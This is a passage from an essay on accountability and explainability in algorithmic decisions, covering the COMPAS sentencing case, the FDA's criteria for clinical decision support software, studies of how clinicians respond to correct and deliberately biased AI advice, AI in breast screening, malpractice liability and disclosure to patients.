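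The judge was therefore answerable in the way Bovens requires. He gave reasons in public, and a higher court examined them and could have overturned the sentence. Nobody answered for the score, because the company was not on trial and the judge could not explain its product. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

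The ruling is an example of what Green criticises. The court accepted a disputed tool largely because a judge would make the final decision and would have read some warnings, without evidence that such warnings change how judges use a score. The philosopher Seth Lazar's argument about public power also applies. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarises it as the requirement that people be able to know how those who govern them use their power, and to challenge it. A defendant can't challenge the tool's weighting when even the state has never seen it.

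People who prefer reliability to explanation can also object, because one of the required warnings was that nobody had yet completed a study validating COMPAS on Wisconsin's population. The judge therefore could neither explain the score nor support it with local test results. Loomis could have disputed the weighting item by item if it had been public, and a local study would at least have let the court ask how often people with his score went on to reoffend.

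## Medicine: when a clinician must be able to review the basis

American medicine has a stricter rule than the one applied to Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge was allowed to consider a COMPAS score without being able to review how COMPAS had weighed the facts. Software that recommends diagnoses or treatments is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations. If the software takes over too much of the clinician's judgement, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require its maker to show that it is safe and effective.

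### The four criteria

Congress created this exemption in December 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets it, though the guidance is not legally binding. Software must meet all four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns of repeated measurements such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
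3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. Its purpose includes letting her independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language what information the software needs, how they developed it, and which patients they tested it on. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data for each patient.

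Clinicians need time to use all this information. The FDA reasons that automation bias gets worse in an emergency, so software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth criterion. For example, a program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may go unregulated, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours does not. There is no fixed cut-off, however. The FDA's Aneesh Deoras said at a March 2026 town hall, recorded in the agency's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that some warnings about harm within 24 hours could still meet the criterion.

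The FDA revised the guidance twice in January 2026. The most important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Such software fails the third criterion because it doesn't give the clinician a choice of options, but the FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. On the ten-level scale of automation, this moves the boundary from offering a few options to suggesting one. It also leaves the maker to judge, at least at first, whether only one option is appropriate.

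### Three tools under the test

A doctor can easily review the basis for a drug-interaction alert. In one of the FDA's examples, software warns a doctor not to prescribe a non-selective beta blocker, a type of heart drug, to a patient with asthma. The doctor can confirm the asthma in the patient's record and follow a link to the drug's official label. But in practice doctors may not do so. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found in 2006 that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were probably irrelevant, but a doctor who dismisses irrelevant alerts all day may also dismiss an important one.

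An image classifier that labels a skin lesion as malignant or benign fails the first criterion, however well it explains its output. It would fail even if it only listed possible diagnoses for a dermatologist, who can examine the lesion herself. Software that works from a radiologist's written report of a scan can pass, because the criterion depends on the type of input rather than on how easily a clinician can check the output. Because the classifier is a device, its maker usually has to provide evidence of how well it performs, which is closer to London's argument for relying on tested reliability.

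The hardest case is a language model that proposes a diagnosis, such as an underactive thyroid, from a patient's symptoms and blood results. The FDA includes a program that suggests diagnoses from such information among its examples of software it would not regulate, and Deoras said that a language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. The same model would be a device if it warned of sepsis, which can kill within hours.

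It is unclear what counts as the "basis" of the thyroid suggestion. The doctor can check that the hormone level is abnormal and that a guideline supports the diagnosis. But the FDA has asked for more in another example, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The program fails only the fourth criterion, partly because the doctor can't see which variables most influenced its recommendation. A language model can list such variables, but the list often leaves out what actually influenced the model.

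The basis for a diagnosis could mean the evidence for it or what caused the model to suggest it. A model could meet the first standard by quoting the patient's record and citing a guideline, but few language models could be shown to meet the second. The evidence may be enough for a doctor treating one patient, because she can confirm the diagnosis with another test. An auditor checking whether the model gives less weight to chest pain in women than in men also needs to know what caused its suggestions.

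Software that advises patients directly fails the third criterion because its user is not a health professional, and there is evidence that patients find such advice hard to use. In a 2026 study of 1,298 members of the British public, Andrew Bean and colleagues found that language models working alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of written cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people without them.

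### Whether clinicians can do the review

The fourth criterion concerns what a maker intends the software to enable. The FDA may ask for evidence that clinicians can use the software's information, but Deoras said the agency had no specific recommendations for how to test this. A product can therefore go unregulated without anyone measuring whether doctors catch its mistakes.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues measured this in an experiment published in JAMA in 2023. The experiment is older and tested a device-type image model rather than exempt software, but it shows how hard the review can be. The participants worked at hospitals in 13 American states, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). McKnight's Senior Living reports that 457 clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart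 failure or chronic lung disease was the likely cause. They saw two cases without AI and six with it. In three of the six, the predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to treat old age as a sign of pneumonia.

Some clinicians, chosen at random, also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much their accuracy changed with AI, in percentage points.

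| AI model | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, and even that gain could be due to chance. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) also reports that explanations did not mitigate the harm. Yet the explanations did show the problem. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

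Even so, if these effects carried over to real patients, AI with explanations would raise a hospital's average accuracy as long as fewer than about a third of cases resembled the biased ones (4.4 / (4.4 + 9.1) = 0.33). Much of the loss in accuracy would fall on patients over 80.

Explanations also added little in a study of brain scans. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes how 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and explanations, but the gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight studies, about 16% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, a survey, 97 clinicians found visual explanations understandable and trustworthy, but this doesn't show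 whether the explanations helped them catch errors.

### Trials with language models

A written argument might be easier to review than a highlighted X-ray. In October 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues reported a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. The doctors who could use GPT-4 therefore had access to better answers than their own but mostly didn't benefit from them.

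The same group found a different pattern in a 2025 study of 92 doctors, which tested decisions about managing patients rather than diagnosing them. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and roughly the same as GPT-4 alone. They also took about two minutes longer per case. Perhaps GPT-4 reminded them of things they would have forgotten, such as a patient's preferences, and they found these additions easier to accept than a rival diagnosis.

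In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how doctors respond to deliberate errors in AI advice, which neither of the other trials did. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its advice. One group received sound advice from ChatGPT on six cases, and the other received advice with planted errors on three of the six. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%, so the errors affected the doctors even though they were free to ignore the advice.

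Less experienced doctors may find this harder. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 interviewees worried about AI giving wrong answers confidently. A consultant surgeon said that you can hear when a junior doctor is unsure, but that a junior doctor may not feel able to question an AI that sounds confident. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they raise the same concern about deskilling as the Polish colonoscopy study.

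The best evidence from real patients is more encouraging. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, studied nearly 40,000 visits. For some clinicians, a language model checked their notes in the background and warned them of possible problems, so the clinician reasoned first and the AI reviewed. Reviewing doctors judged that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without the tool, but the study found no significant difference in how patients fared.

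Goh's first trial is not enough to conclude that hospitals should remove the doctor, because someone had already examined those patients and written down the relevant facts. Lack and colleagues also cite a review which found that very few studies claiming AI outperforms clinicians were suitably designed. But today's models are considerably stronger than GPT-4, and the gap may have widened if doctors' ability to judge AI advice has not improved as quickly.

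### Testing software as medicine tests doctors

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on another approach, which relies less on each doctor's review. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes it as something like a doctor's training and licensing for generative AI. The AI would take standard tests of clinical knowledge and safety, then show that it works in practice, for example by running alongside doctors on real cases without affecting care. After that, it would be re-tested periodically.

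The amount of testing could depend on what the software does and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists four levels of activity: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. A heart-risk score is at the first level, and a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care is at the second.

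The comparison with doctors has limits. A hospital can ask a licensed doctor to justify a particular decision, and a medical board can revoke her licence. A test score gives the patient neither an explanation nor anyone to hold accountable. Lenz also notes that the FDA doesn't discuss how makers should set the standards that software with varying outputs must meet.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, though Lenz says it has been reluctant to do so in practice. The agency received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the proposals are neither draft nor final guidance, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion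 Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that they leave open which generative AI functions count as devices.

### Three ways to divide the work in breast screening

Breast screening shows what large-scale testing can establish. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although they find cancer in only about one woman in 200. AI can take over part of this reading in several ways.

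AI can replace one of the two radiologists who read each screening mammogram. In a Stockholm study of 55,581 women, published by Karin Dembrower and colleagues in 2023, one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. This arrangement halves the number of initial readings radiologists do, although they still have to discuss any scan that either the radiologist or the AI flags. It is also the easiest arrangement to audit if the radiologist records her opinion before seeing the AI's result, because an auditor can then list every disagreement and check which reading was right.

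AI can also determine how many radiologists read each scan. In the Swedish MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång, AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The trial randomly assigned women to this system or to the usual reading by two radiologists.

| | Sorted by AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
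| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Sorting by AI cut the reading load by 44% and found 29% more cancers. The last row, published in 2026, is a more demanding test because it counts cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those the readers missed. The AI group had 11 fewer of these, a difference that could be due to chance but shows that the group did not do meaningfully worse. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, far more than the 11, so most of the extra ones would not have appeared before the next screening. Finding them early will have helped some patients, but some of the cancers might never have caused harm.

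An auditor of this system can compare the cancers found at each risk score and check whether the AI gave low scores to women who were soon diagnosed with cancer. But the radiologists saw the AI's score while reading the images, so their readings are not an independent check on it.

The most radical option is for AI to clear some scans without anyone looking at them. In 2020, Dembrower and colleagues simulated this with past mammograms. Clearing the 60% of scans with the lowest AI scores would have missed none of the cancers that radiologists had found, while clearing 80% would have missed 2.6% of them.

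Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, 500 of whom have a cancer that radiologists would find. If the AI clears 80,000 scans and misses 2.6% of the cancers, 13 women will wrongly get the all-clear. If an auditor asks radiologists to reread a random 5,000 of the cleared scans, there is a 43% chance that the sample will include none of those 13 women's scans. Matching all the cleared scans with cancer registries would work better, but that takes years, and by then the programme may have changed its AI. If the programme keeps the images, radiologists can at least re-examine the scans of women who later fell ill.

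### Who is liable when the doctor follows or overrides the AI

Under American malpractice law, a doctor is generally liable if she harms a patient by giving worse care than a competent doctor would. Using AI doesn't change that standard. In 2019, Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen concluded that a doctor who gives the usual treatment is fairly safe from liability, even if the AI correctly recommended something else. If she follows unusual advice from the AI and the patient is harmed, she may be liable. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they already planned, so its advice goes unused in the cases where it could help most. This may change if following AI becomes part of the usual standard of care.

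Overriding the AI also carries legal risk. In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI had flagged the bleed, but only 50% did when the AI had missed it too, even though the radiologist had made the same mistake in both cases. Auditors need a stored record of the AI's warnings, but that record could also encourage doctors to order tests they think are unnecessary.

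Patients can also sue hospitals and software makers, but the independent-review test may help makers defend themselves. A company can argue that it designed its software for doctors who would check each recommendation. That could make the doctor a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little control over. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for how they use AI. Few court rulings clarify how to divide the blame. When Michelle Mello and Neel Guha reviewed American cases in 2024, they found only 51 decisions about physical injuries involving software of any kind.

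A new European Product Liability Directive will shift some of the burden of proof to makers. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a patient to prove that a product was defective, a court can presume that it was, provided the patient shows that a defect is likely. Makers will then find it harder to benefit from being unable to explain their systems.

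### What a patient must be told

Doctors generally have to tell patients about the risks and alternatives that matter to their choice. No general American rule counts the use of AI among these, but some states have passed their own rules. Texas has required health providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care since January 2026, with more time in emergencies. California has required a notice on AI-generated messages about a patient's health since 2025, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. That exception has the same weakness as the loan officer's signature, because if a doctor approves messages without properly reading them, the patient loses the only warning.

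Lack and colleagues describe the view, held by some ethicists, that informed consent requires a patient to know, step by step, how an AI reached its output. They reply that no post hoc explanation has reliably shown this, so a doctor who promised one would probably mislead the patient. The doctor can accurately say what the AI did, how well it performed in tests on similar patients, and whether a person checked the result. In a screening programme where AI can clear scans without human review, that means telling women before they attend that a radiologist might never look at theirs.
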